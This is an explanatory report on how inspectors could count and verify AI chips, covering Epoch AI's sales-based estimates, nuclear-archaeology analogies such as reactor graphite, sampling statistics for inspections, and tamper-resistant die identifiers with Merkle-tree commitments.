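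TPUs have no market price to divide revenue by, so the researchers estimate one from the cost of production. They add up the cost of the processor dies, the HBM, the packaging and the other parts, then allow for Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the price as its gross margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

The result is sensitive to that margin, which could plausibly be from 50% to 65%. The newest TPU in the model, the v7, costs about $5,000 to make. Google would pay $10,000 for it at a 50% margin and over $14,000 at 65%, so the same spending would buy 30% fewer chips at the higher margin. Epoch AI settles on a median price of $12,000, while one research firm estimated $8,000.

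The mix of models matters even more for computing power. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about when Broadcom switched from each TPU model to the next, along with its estimate of Broadcom's margins. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%, mainly because Epoch now assumed that Google moved to more advanced chips sooner.

Google's share of Broadcom's revenue is also becoming harder to isolate. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes growing shipments of TPUs for the AI developer Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for one quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that OpenAI's first chip began shipping only in the quarter before that, so outsiders have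 little history for estimating OpenAI's share.

Amazon designs Trainium chips and rents out computing time on them, so it has no chip sales revenue to divide by a price. At first, Epoch AI worked from data centres instead. It used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that two large sites used by Anthropic held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then estimated what share of all Trainium2 chips these were, which gave a total of 2.5 million. In a note in its table, last edited on 28 January 2026, Epoch AI said its researchers were "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million.

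On 5 February Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million Trainium chips. The original estimate was about 80% too high, and Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure in March. This is a better test of such estimates than the Hopper comparison, because the researchers published their number before Amazon published its own. It is only one case, though, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page names Trainium as the estimate in which it has least confidence. The new figure is also Amazon's own claim, so it gives an inspector no independent check. Amazon said the chips had "landed", which might mean delivered or already running.

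Huawei offers neither a usable revenue figure nor a disclosure of this kind, so Epoch AI combines estimates from outside analysts.

### Counting from wafers, packaging and memory

The supply of wafers, HBM and packaging limits how many chips companies can make. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a separate dataset, AI Chip Components, estimates how much of the world's supply went into chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It takes the number of chips from the sales dataset and works out which parts those chips must have used, so it is not a second count of the chips.

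For wafers, the formula is:

**wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share that survive packaging)**

Suppose a company sold 1 million chips with one processor die each. If 60 dies fit on a wafer, 80% of them work, and 95% of those survive packaging, the company needed about 22,000 wafers.

The researchers must also decide when the factories used the parts, because a chip sold in spring may contain a wafer finished in winter. They assume that TSMC finished the wafer ten weeks before the sale, and that packaging, which uses the HBM, began about eight weeks before the sale. A quarter has 13 weeks, so they assign ten-thirteenths of the wafers to the quarter before the sale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives twelve weeks for the wafers, which would move nearly all of them back a quarter. The choice affects quarterly estimates much more than annual ones.

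Revenue reflects only chips that have been sold, so the calculation must also account for unsold ones. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, made up of parts, half-finished chips and finished chips. Epoch AI estimates how much of this inventory belongs to AI chips, then divides by production cost instead of price, because accountants value inventory at what it cost to make.

An inspector who looked only at sales would miss chips in storage, which can number in the hundreds of thousands. New US restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with H20s it couldn't sell, and it wrote down their value by $1.9 billion. At the estimated production cost, this comes to 600,000–700,000 chips, which matches separate reports and is good evidence for the cost estimate. Reuters later reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025.

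On the supply side, the wafer estimate is again revenue divided by price. TSMC earned about $8 billion from its 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity for advanced packaging, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates. For HBM, it divides a memory maker's HBM revenue by that company's estimated market share.

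By these estimates, the four designers used about 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in 2025 and about 90% of the world's HBM by value. The chip count based on sales is therefore consistent with the estimated supply. If those chips had needed 130% of the available packaging capacity, either the count or the capacity estimate would have to be wrong. This check would not catch a count that was too low.

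The unexplained remainder can still be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, about 36% of the HBM supply, worth some $2.65 billion, did not go into the four designers' chips. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling HBM before US export restrictions took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent them around 7 million stacks in December, which Epoch AI values at $1.3–1.7 billion. Those shipments would explain about half to two-thirds of the remainder. In the next quarter, with the restrictions in force, the remainder fell to 15% of supply.

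The two datasets share their most uncertain inputs. If the assumed price of an H100 is too high, the sales count will be too low, and so will the estimated use of wafers, packaging and HBM. Both datasets also rely on Nvidia's accounts and on estimates of what HBM costs per gigabyte. The supply figures are largely independent of these inputs, since they come from TSMC, the memory makers and the analysts who follow them.

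Other analysts' estimates provide a partial check. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 wafers of packaging in 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 187,000. For Google's TPUs, JP Morgan estimated 70,000 wafers and Epoch AI 51,000, though JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom made for other companies. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so outsiders can't tell how independent its numbers are.

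Inspectors with access to the companies' records could instead calculate chip output from parts, without using prices. Suppose delivery notes showed that memory makers had sent Nvidia's packager 288 million gigabytes of HBM. Each Nvidia B300 has 288 gigabytes, so this is enough for 1 million of them, or 950,000 if 5% failed in packaging. Nvidia fixes the amount of memory in each model, so memory per chip is a much steadier conversion factor than price.

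The chip count would still depend on which model the packager was making. The same memory, after the same losses, would be enough for 3.4 million H100s, because each has only 80 gigabytes. The inspectors would also need to know how much HBM was still in a warehouse.

### How many AI chips have companies sold?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e when the sales dataset launched in January 2026. A later version of Epoch AI's methodology gives about 20 million, with over 10 million of them sold in 2025. These figures compare chips by peak 8-bit operations per second, so one TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. In July 2026 the New York Times, as quoted in chipbriefing's *Weekly*, also attributed a figure of about 20 million to Epoch AI, but as the number of chips in data centres. Both could be right, since many of the chips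 are weaker than an H100 and others are stronger.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual models and quarters span about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, though those for Nvidia's Hopper chips are narrower. For TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, its central estimate is 441,000, with an interval of 261,000 to 628,000. By the third quarter, Broadcom was shipping roughly 800,000 TPUs, equal to 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

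The world total is an estimate of sales and deliveries, not of the present stock. It starts in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the other designers, and Epoch AI doesn't subtract scrapped chips. It also leaves out several smaller programmes, including Meta's and Microsoft's, which Epoch AI thinks make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If that pace held through 2026, companies would sell about 25 million H100e that year, more than in all previous years in the dataset combined. The cumulative total would then depend mostly on the newest chips, whose prices outsiders have had the least time to learn.

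## Does a chip or a chip factory keep a physical record as reactor graphite does?

Estimates of chip output based on revenue depend on the company's accounts, and an inspector with better access would still depend on somebody's paperwork. Many plutonium reactors, however, have a core of graphite blocks, and the neutrons that made the plutonium also altered the graphite. Inspectors can measure that change decades later to estimate how much plutonium the reactor made, even if every logbook is gone.

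No trace in a chip factory seems able to serve as a record of past output the way reactor graphite does, mainly because the same machines can make many different chips.

### How graphite records a reactor's output

A graphite core is a stack of blocks with channels running through it for the fuel. Operators replace the fuel often, but the blocks normally stay in place for the reactor's whole life. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) describes cores with up to 2,000 channels, each about six metres long. Some of the neutrons from the fuel pass through the graphite, and the neutron fluence is the total number that have passed through each square centimetre over the reactor's life. The fluence and the amount of plutonium produced both rise in proportion to the number of atoms split in the fuel, so an inspector who knows the fluence can work out how much plutonium the reactor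 made.

The useful evidence is in the graphite's impurities. Even highly purified graphite contains traces of boron, titanium and other elements, often at around one part per million. Natural boron is a mixture of two isotopes, boron-10 and boron-11. Boron-10 readily absorbs slow neutrons, which split it into lithium and helium, while boron-11 hardly absorbs them. The proportion of boron-10 therefore falls gradually as the reactor runs.

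Measuring the remaining boron-10 alone would not help much, because nobody knows how much boron that piece of graphite contained when it was new. But the original ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 is known, because it is simply the natural one, about 0.248. Comparing today's ratio with the natural ratio is the basis of the graphite isotope ratio method. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

**R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ)**

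R is the ratio today, R₀ is the natural ratio and Φ is the fluence. The remaining term, σ, is the cross-section, which measures how readily boron-10 absorbs a neutron. Physicists express it as an area, and for slow neutrons it is about 3,840 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Suppose 10²⁰ neutrons have passed through each square centimetre. Then σΦ is 0.384, and:

**R = 0.248 × e^(−0.384) ≈ 0.169**

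About a third of the boron-10 is gone. The inspector does this calculation in reverse, using a measured ratio of 0.169 to solve for the fluence. A 1% error in the measured ratio would cause an error of about 2.6% in the fluence.

Boron works less well at much higher fluences. At ten times the fluence, the formula gives a ratio of only 0.005, so a little boron from outside can distort the result. Contamination with natural boron equal to 1% of what was left in the sample would make the inspector underestimate the fluence by about 8%, compared with an error of only about 1% at the lower fluence. Boron is everywhere in the environment, so laboratories have to clean the samples carefully. For high fluences, researchers have used titanium instead, because titanium-48 absorbs neutrons and turns into titanium-49 far more slowly.

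The formula is too simple for a real reactor, where neutrons travel at many different speeds and boron-10 absorbs the fast ones less readily. Inspectors instead build a computer model of one fuel channel and the graphite around it. The model gives a curve linking the isotope ratio at a given point to the grams of plutonium made in each centimetre of nearby fuel. Gesh reports that boron and uranium isotope measurements at BEPO, an early British research reactor, indicated about 0.16 grams per centimetre at one location.

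Sampling every channel would be impractical, so the last step is to fit a smooth three-dimensional map through the results and add up the plutonium across the whole core. A fairly small number of samples is enough because neutrons travel a long way in graphite between collisions, which keeps the fluence from changing abruptly from one place to the next.

### The blind test at Trawsfynydd

Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales, generated electricity from 1965 to 1991, according to World Nuclear News' *Decommissioning milestone reached at Trawsfynydd*. Starting in 1995, researchers from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested the method on one of its two reactors. They obtained 90 graphite samples for £90,500. The operator, Nuclear Electric, gave them the reactor's design and operating history but withheld its plutonium figures until they had finished.

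The researchers estimated that the reactor had made 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a calculated standard error of 5.2%, or about 24 significant quantities. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) reports that the estimate was within 0.3% of the operator's own figure, a difference of less than one and a half significant quantities.

This is an impressive result, but it doesn't show that the method is accurate to 0.3%. An estimate with a true standard error of 5.2% would come that close by luck about one time in twenty. The samples also contained so little titanium that the researchers needed special statistical techniques to correct for bias in the measurements. Although the researchers didn't know the answer in advance, they knew how the operator had managed its fuel, which a less helpful government might refuse to tell them.

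That kind of knowledge makes the estimate much more accurate. In the 1990s the laboratory calculated that about 30 well-placed samples would give a production reactor's output with a standard error of 7%, even if inspectors knew very little about how it had run. The calculation allowed the graphite's temperature to vary over a range of 400°C, for example. When researchers repeated it with a range of 40°C and similarly better knowledge of the fuel, the error fell to about 2.6%. By 2014, Wood and colleagues said the method could achieve an error below 2% for well-characterised graphite reactors, though they didn't claim that accuracy for the Trawsfynydd test.

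### Four properties of the graphite trace

The trace is cumulative. If a state ran its reactor for an extra three months without logging them, the neutrons from that run would still add to the fluence. An inspector could find that the reactor made more plutonium than the state declared without knowing when the secret run took place.

Physics also ties the graphite record to plutonium output. Standard nuclear data libraries list the cross-sections and natural isotope ratios, so Russian or Chinese scientists could check an American calculation without trusting American data. The operator's purpose doesn't change this link. Trawsfynydd was a commercial power station, but it still made tonnes of plutonium because the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbed neutrons.

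The trace is permanent because the method uses isotopes that are stable or decay extremely slowly. A reactor that shut down in 1970 still has the isotope ratios it had then.

Finally, the trace is hard to remove. Gesh calls the method resistant to tampering because only neutrons can cause the changes in isotope ratios that it measures. Irradiating the graphite further would only make the reactor seem to have produced more plutonium. To understate production, a state would have to replace the graphite or add fresh impurities to it.

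Accidents have shown that the record in reactor graphite could be altered. Several Russian production reactors had repeated leaks of cooling water or steam into the graphite. Wood and colleagues warn that impurities in the water could "reset the meter", because they would have their natural isotope ratios. Inspectors could avoid the affected areas or try to separate the newer impurities from the old. Deliberate forgery would be harder than accidental contamination, because the false ratios would have to agree across several elements and many parts of the core.

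Russian operators also replaced graphite sleeves that lined the fuel channels, and a new sleeve would have received only part of the reactor's lifetime fluence. But the sleeves are about a centimetre thick and samples from the permanent blocks are several centimetres long, so an inspector is unlikely to mistake one for the other. Dismantling the core would be a more serious problem. The isotope ratios would survive, but inspectors would no longer know each block's original position in the reactor, which they need to build the map.

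### What inspectors cannot learn from graphite

The method requires access to the core. *Trepanning Graphite Samples at a Shutdown Magnox Reactor* (Bowerman, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) describes a second exercise at Trawsfynydd, in 2022, for which an American team shipped its equipment to Wales in four containers and spent five weeks at the station's other reactor. The team lowered a cutting tool on a cable to between 12 and 20 metres below the working floor and had to record the position of each sample to within 6 millimetres. Working in protective clothing, they collected 48 samples from four channels, half for the American estimate of the reactor's total energy output and half for the British operator, which was planning to dismantle the reactor.

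The operator's staff opened the reactor for the team and handled radiation safety. A government with something to hide could refuse to cooperate. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon also has a graphite core, and samples from it might have helped settle the dispute over the country's plutonium output, but inspectors never got them.

Even a perfect estimate would cover only the reactors that inspectors know about. It would also overstate how much plutonium the state ended up with, because it would count all the plutonium made in the fuel, and reprocessing plants typically recover 95–99% of that. Wood and colleagues put the resulting uncertainty at 1–2% of total production, which is very hard to reduce. The graphite would also be the same whether the plutonium then went into warheads, into storage or to an ally.

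Some reactors have no graphite. Researchers have applied the isotope method to metal parts from research reactors, including one cooled and moderated with heavy water, but this work is less advanced. Researchers could also analyse the waste left after operators extract the plutonium. In *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024) tried to identify which of three reactor types a waste sample came from, how much energy each kilogram of the fuel had released and how long ago the fuel was last used. In 600 tests, their method identified the wrong reactor type once and gave an inconclusive result once. The samples were all simulated, however, and real waste tanks may contain a mixture from many batches of fuel.

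### The weaker record in enrichment plants

HEU production leaves no physical record as dependable as reactor graphite. An early US study found no physical trace that inspectors could readily use to work out how much uranium a plant had enriched.

Fetter had suggested measuring the depleted tails. Enriching uranium in uranium-235 also concentrates uranium-234, a rarer and lighter isotope, and the amount left in the tails depends on how highly the plant enriched its product. In *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, Sharp (2013) calculated that, for a small, simple programme where inspectors knew the isotopes in the original uranium, they could use this to determine the ratio of product to tails to within 13% for uranium enriched to 90%. For a plant that had made 200 kg, this would leave an uncertainty of nearly one significant quantity.

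The method quickly gets worse in less favourable cases. The share of uranium-234 in natural uranium varies from mine to mine, and if inspectors don't know the share in the uranium a plant used, they may be able to tell only whether it made reactor fuel or weapons material. Large programmes are harder still to reconstruct, because they often fed their tails back into a plant for further enrichment, which destroyed the evidence. A state can also hide containers of tails far more easily than a reactor core.

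A newer idea uses the plant's gaskets, the seals between pipes, some of which are made of PTFE (Teflon). Uranium gas gives off alpha particles, which break the plastic's long molecules to a depth of about 20 micrometres. Most of these particles come from uranium-234. Highly enriched uranium contains more of it, so it damages the plastic faster.

Connick, Hirst and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction*, measured this damage by melting samples and recording how much heat they released as they solidified. Undamaged PTFE released 18.9 joules per gram. From their measurements they estimated that a year next to uranium enriched to 5% would raise this to 20.5, and a year next to 90% enriched uranium to 27.3, differences easily large enough to measure.

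The samples had never been in an enrichment plant, though, and the researchers simulated the radiation with a beam of helium ions from an accelerator. A single gasket would also be ambiguous, because a small amount of weapons-grade uranium does the same damage as about 280 times as much uranium enriched to 5%. Inspectors could resolve this with a second gasket from another part of the plant, but a state that knew about the method could replace the gaskets.

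### Is there anything similar in a chip factory?

Many machines in a chip factory wear, collect residue and log their operation counts. The table compares the most plausible traces with graphite on the same four properties.

| Possible trace | Cumulative? | Tied to output by physics? | Permanent? | Hard to remove? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor graphite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the core is intact |
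| Machine logs and counters | Until someone resets them | Only to machine operations | Only if someone keeps the files | No |
| Electricity and chemical use | If all the bills survive | Loosely | Only on paper | Partly, since suppliers keep copies |
| Residues in machines | No | No | No | No |
| Wear on photomasks | Partly | Loosely | No | No |
| Wear in a used chip | Yes, for use | No, for production | Partly | Yes, but the owner can hide the chip |
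| Identifier burned into a die | No | No | Yes | Usually, but the owner can hide the chip |

The machine logs are the most detailed of these. A modern factory tracks each batch of wafers through hundreds of steps, and its machines count their own operations so that engineers know when to replace parts. Suppose a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto wafers, has counted 1 million exposures. The factory processed 100,000 wafers if each went through that machine ten times, but only 50,000 if each went through twenty times. The number of passes depends on the chip design and on how the factory divides the work among its machines.

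A detailed log would resolve this by listing the batch and design for every exposure, but it is an ordinary computer file belonging to the factory, and someone with the right access can edit it. The bare counter might be harder to alter but is much less informative, and counters that track the life of a part usually restart when an engineer replaces that part. Inspectors could fit their own sealed counters, but these would record nothing about chips the factory had already made.

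Suppliers keep their own records of a factory's electricity and chemical use, which helps an inspector, but the error in an estimate based on them would be large compared with the number of AI chips. A factory might process 100,000 wafers a month, of which 10,000 are for AI chips. Even if an inspector could use its bills to estimate total production to within 5%, which would be very good, the uncertainty would be 5,000 wafers, or half of the AI production. With 60 dies on each wafer and typical losses in testing and packaging, that is more than 200,000 chips.

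Wood and colleagues report that even at Hanford, a US site that existed to make plutonium, by-products of making fuel and processing waste were only weakly correlated with total plutonium production. Estimating output from by-products should be harder at a chip factory that serves dozens of customers.

Residues are even less promising. Chemicals build up on the inside walls of the machines that deposit and etch material, but factories clean these machines constantly because loose particles ruin chips. A residue might reveal what materials a factory had used recently, but not which chips they went into, because an AI processor and a phone processor contain much the same silicon, copper and insulating material.

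Photomasks are the closest thing a chip factory has to a physical record of making a particular product. A photomask is the template for one layer of one chip design, so a mask for the H100 can't have printed a phone chip. Repeated exposure to intense light gradually degrades masks or the films that protect them, so in principle an examiner might estimate how heavily a factory had used one. But factories clean their masks, replace the films and order duplicates, so a worn H100 mask would be good evidence that the factory had made H100s but wouldn't reliably show how many. A factory could also destroy a mask far more easily than a reactor operator could dispose of a core.

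The traces left in the factory's machines are all hard to interpret because the factory can switch products. TSMC has made Nvidia's H100 and Apple's phone processors with closely related versions of the same manufacturing process. Even if inspectors knew exactly how many wafers a production line had processed, they would still need to know which chips were on them. A reactor operator has less freedom, because a reactor running on uranium fuel produces plutonium even when it is run to generate electricity, whereas a chip factory making phone processors produces no AI chips.

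### Wear and identifiers in the chips themselves

A chip changes physically with use. Its transistors slow slightly with age, electric current gradually shifts metal atoms in the wiring, and repeated heating and cooling strains the solder joints. These changes could help an inspector who suspects that an owner has been running chips it claims to keep in storage. They would give only a rough estimate of how long a chip had run, because they also depend on temperature and voltage, and some transistor ageing partly reverses when the power is off.

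Chip wear doesn't measure production, because it comes from use. A chip that has spent three years sealed in a warehouse has almost no wear, but it is still part of the factory's output. Reactor graphite does keep a record of production, because neutrons pass through it while the fissile material is being made.

An identifier on a die is evidence of that die only. A manufacturer can give each die a unique number by permanently changing tiny fuses in its circuits, and the number is difficult to change afterwards. In some cases it includes the wafer the die came from. If a company numbered its chips strictly in order, a chip numbered 500,000 would suggest that it had made at least that many. But the company chooses its own numbering system, and it can skip numbers or start a new series for a secret batch. Inspectors would need a trustworthy list of all the numbers issued, which would also be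 a company record.

Inspectors can examine the chips themselves by taking one from a server, reading its identifier and running a test program to see whether it performs like an H100. If there is still doubt, a laboratory can strip down one chip layer by layer and examine its circuits under a microscope, which would destroy only one of the owner's thousands of chips. Governments are much less willing to let foreigners study the plutonium in their warheads, because precise measurements could reveal how the weapons work. Melting together metal from two reactors can also obscure where the plutonium came from, whereas each chip remains a separate object with its own identifier.

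Even checking the declared chips this closely gives no evidence about hidden ones, whereas the researchers at Trawsfynydd could estimate how much plutonium the reactor had made without finding or weighing it.

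## What changes when millions of separate items must be counted?

To account for the plutonium in a processing plant, inspectors have to weigh each batch, analyse a sample and calculate how much plutonium the batch contains. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its instruments all read 1% too high, its books will overstate the year's output by about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Repeating the measurements would reduce random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it wouldn't remove the 1% error, which is the same in every measurement.

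Inspectors can count chips individually. If a company lists 8,000 chips and inspectors find 7,999, one is unaccounted for, and they know its serial number. They can ask who last used it, when it left its server and where it went. They can't ask this about a particular gram of plutonium. The chip may be in a repair shop, or a clerk may have mistyped its number, but the company has to explain what happened to that specific chip.

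Nuclear inspectors treat material as separate items where they can. After measuring the plutonium in a container, they may close the container with a numbered seal and check the seal on later visits instead of measuring again. Baker reports that the IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020. He estimates that its inspectors also examined about 140,000 items a year, assuming full stocktakes at 560 facilities with 250 items each.

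Chips are difficult to count because there are so many of them. The United States built 14 reactors to make plutonium for weapons, and all the nuclear-armed states together built a few dozen. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring how developers use AI chips, suggests that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, checking every TPU from that quarter would take about 800 inspectors a full year, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

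### How many chips do inspectors need to check?

Inspectors don't have to check every chip, because a random sample can show whether a substantial share of a list is missing. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, a chip chosen at random has a 99% chance of being present. Two chosen at random have a 0.99 × 0.99 chance of both being present, and so on. If p is the share missing and n is the number of checks, then:

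**chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If 1% of the chips are missing, 100 checks give a 63% chance of finding at least one missing chip, and 299 checks give a 95% chance. If only 0.5% are missing, inspectors need 598 checks for the same 95% chance.

The length of the list doesn't appear in the formula, so 299 checks work about as well for 20 million chips as for 100,000. Very short lists need fewer checks, because inspectors won't check the same chip twice. If one chip is missing from a list of 100, they need only 95 checks.

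For a treaty, however, the number of missing chips is likely to matter more than their share of the list. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips is equally useful to its owner whether the country has declared 100,000 chips or 20 million, but it is a much smaller share of the longer list. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

| Chips on the list | If 1% are missing | If 10,000 are missing |
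|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 299 | 29 |
| 1 million | 299 | 299 |
| 10 million | 299 | 2,995 |
| 20 million | 299 | 5,990 |

The last figure is still manageable. Inspectors would have to repeat the checks, since a chip that was present in January may be gone by March, but even monthly rounds would come to about 72,000 checks a year. That is roughly half the number of items Baker estimates the IAEA already examines, and at Shavit's rate it would take 72 inspectors.

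Baker considered a far more extreme case, with 2.5 billion chips in the world. To have a 90% chance of detecting a violation that used 10,000 chips for a year, inspectors would need to examine about 580,000 chips annually. If the violation needed 100,000 chips, they would need to examine only about 58,000. Doubling the number of chips in the world doubles the number of checks, but Baker argues that a world with so many chips would be much richer and could afford the checks.

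Shavit proposed that chips keep records of their own work, which inspectors would read to detect a forbidden training run. Such a run is harder to find than a missing chip. In his example, which assumes a future world with 10 million chips, the run would occupy about 1,300 of them, or roughly one in 8,000, for 30 days. A 90% chance of catching it within a month of its end would require 232 inspectors to check about 232,000 chips a year.

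Finding every chip in a sample doesn't prove that none are missing from the full list. Suppose inspectors check 299 chips from a list of 20 million and find them all. If 100,000 of the listed chips were at a secret site, inspectors would still have had a 22% chance of finding all 299.

Inspectors could also wrongly accuse an honest company. If 0.2% of its chips are away for repair on any given day, a sample of 299 has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would need up-to-date repair records to avoid making this mistake often.

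### When does sampling work?

The calculation assumes that inspectors have an accurate list of what each owner should have. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that without such a list, inspectors at a data centre can't tell whether anything is missing. American officials have records of the chips that exporters shipped to each buyer, but these are running totals, and the buyer may since have moved or scrapped some of the chips. US rules don't generally require owners to keep an inventory log, except at foreign data centres that the US government has approved in advance under a special programme. Those data centres must also report twice a year.

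Inspectors must also give owners little time to produce a chip. Suppose a company keeps 1% of its listed chips at a secret site. If inspectors ask for one of those chips, the company can fetch it within a month but probably not within two hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring buyers to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice, and rate this as highly effective, although no one yet uses it to enforce export controls. Shavit suggests that owners who don't want inspectors inside their data centres could send the servers to a neutral site. An owner might claim that a chip had just left for another data centre, so Baker proposes requiring each site to keep the chips it receives for a minimum period.

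Finally, inspectors must be able to tell that the chip they are shown is the one they asked for. Without a reliable identity check, an owner with one spare chip could present it under a different number each time.

Even if the owner meets all these conditions, sampling from a list gives no information about chips that were never on it. Baker's scheme partly addresses this by having inspectors also count the chips in a server room and check some of their identifiers against the list. This could expose undeclared chips, but only in declared buildings.

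Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. They cite data from Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. If dangerous AI development comes to need fewer chips, Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to become impractical sooner than monitoring declared ones.

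### Stickers, serial numbers and fuses

A sticker is the easiest identifier to copy, because anyone with a label printer can make one. In 2026, US prosecutors alleged that men linked to Supermicro had put serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

Many devices also keep a serial number in their firmware, the basic software built into the hardware. An inspector can type a command to read the number from memory on the circuit board. Faking this number takes more skill than printing a label, but someone with full control of the machine may be able to change it if the memory is rewritable. They could also alter the software to return whatever number the inspector expects.

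The identifier fused into a die is much harder to change. Naci Cankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes the standard version, called an electronic chip ID. It typically gives the production batch, the wafer and the die's position on that wafer. The factory blows the fuses while testing the wafer, before packaging.

A blown fuse can't be restored. If 0 is an intact fuse and 1 a blown one, a forger could change 0101 to 0111 by blowing another fuse, but not to 0011, because the second fuse is already blown. To write any number, the forger would have to open each chip's package and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam. Cankaya thinks laboratories could detect traces of the acid used to open the package, though he found no published work demonstrating this as a way to catch tampering.

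Copying an identifier is easier than changing one. The identifier is a number, so a forger who has read it from a real chip could program a cheap device to return it. Inspectors can make this harder by connecting their own reader to the chip's test pins, which bypasses the owner's software. They can also make the chip do a demanding calculation that a cheap device couldn't finish in time. But an owner with another real chip of the same model might still be able to make it return a missing chip's number.

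A secret key inside the chip would be a stronger check. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip uses the key to calculate a reply that no device without the key could produce. An observer who copied this reply couldn't reuse it, because the inspector would send a different number next time. However, someone could extract the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this the main security problem for chips that report their own location, since anyone with the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

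Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's built-in protections, but he argues that most such attacks would cause damage that is nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. Another possibility is a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose responses depend on tiny random differences between dies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this as a way to identify chips, but notes that its security and feasibility need more research.

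### Could TSMC commit to a list of every die?

Cankaya proposes that TSMC protect its list of die identifiers against later tampering by publishing a cryptographic hash of it, as Reistad and colleagues did for one file from the Norwegian reactor. TSMC would use a structure called a Merkle tree to cover millions of dies with one hash.

Suppose the list has only four dies, A, B, C and D. TSMC computes a hash of each die's record. It joins the hashes of A and B and computes a new hash from the pair, then does the same for C and D. It then joins and hashes these two results to get a single short string called the root. TSMC publishes only the root. If anyone later changes one digit in A's record, A's hash changes, so the hash of A and B changes, and so does the root.

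TSMC could also prove that a particular die was on the list without disclosing the others. For die C, it would give the inspector C's record, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The inspector would recompute the root and compare it with the published one. For a list of 10 million dies, the proof would need only 24 hashes. TSMC should add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Batch and wafer numbers follow a pattern, so an outsider might otherwise guess the records from their hashes.

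This would cost almost nothing, and the method is well tested. Cankaya notes that a public system for logging website security certificates uses it and has recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013. Website owners have a strong reason to register their certificates, because Google's Chrome browser requires them to be in the logs. An unlisted chip, however, works as well as a listed one, and its absence from the list matters only if an inspector finds the chip.

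Cankaya infers that TSMC "in all likelihood" has a complete list, because the standard is more than ten years old and factories need identifiers to trace defects. This is good reason to think someone has the records, but weaker evidence that TSMC has all of them, since chip companies often pay specialist firms to test their wafers. A testing firm or Nvidia might have the fullest list, and that company would then have to publish the root.

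Cankaya also considers the objection that the original list might be false, but calls this contrived in a footnote. Someone would have had to make secret chips before governments wanted any and pressure TSMC into leaving them off the list without a whistleblower noticing.

This is a fairly strong reply for chips made several years ago. TSMC needed accurate records to find faults in its own production, and it had little to gain from leaving out dies that no inspector was looking for. But the root only shows that nobody has changed the list since TSMC published it. Cankaya warns that a corrupt employee could alter the production database, and one might have done so already.

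The reply doesn't work for future chips. Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a new root for each new batch. Once governments use the list to enforce an agreement, a state that wants secret chips will have a reason to keep them off it. Inspectors would therefore need to watch the factory as well.

A cheat might not need to manufacture anything in secret. Suppose a foundry makes 6 million AI dies in a year and records 1.2 million as failing their tests. If 1% of those failure records were false, 12,000 working dies could leave the factory as scrap. To guard against this, the list should include failed dies with their test results. An inspector who later found one of them running in a server would know that its record was false.

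Some omissions are easy to spot because each identifier typically gives a die's position on a particular wafer, and every wafer of the same design has the same number of positions. A list with 59 dies from a wafer that should have 60 is clearly incomplete. A forger would do better to leave out whole wafers or batches, but then the list might not match the foundry's wafer orders or the memory makers' HBM deliveries. The root makes the list much harder to alter later but only slightly harder to falsify from the start, because inspectors would have to compare these records anyway.

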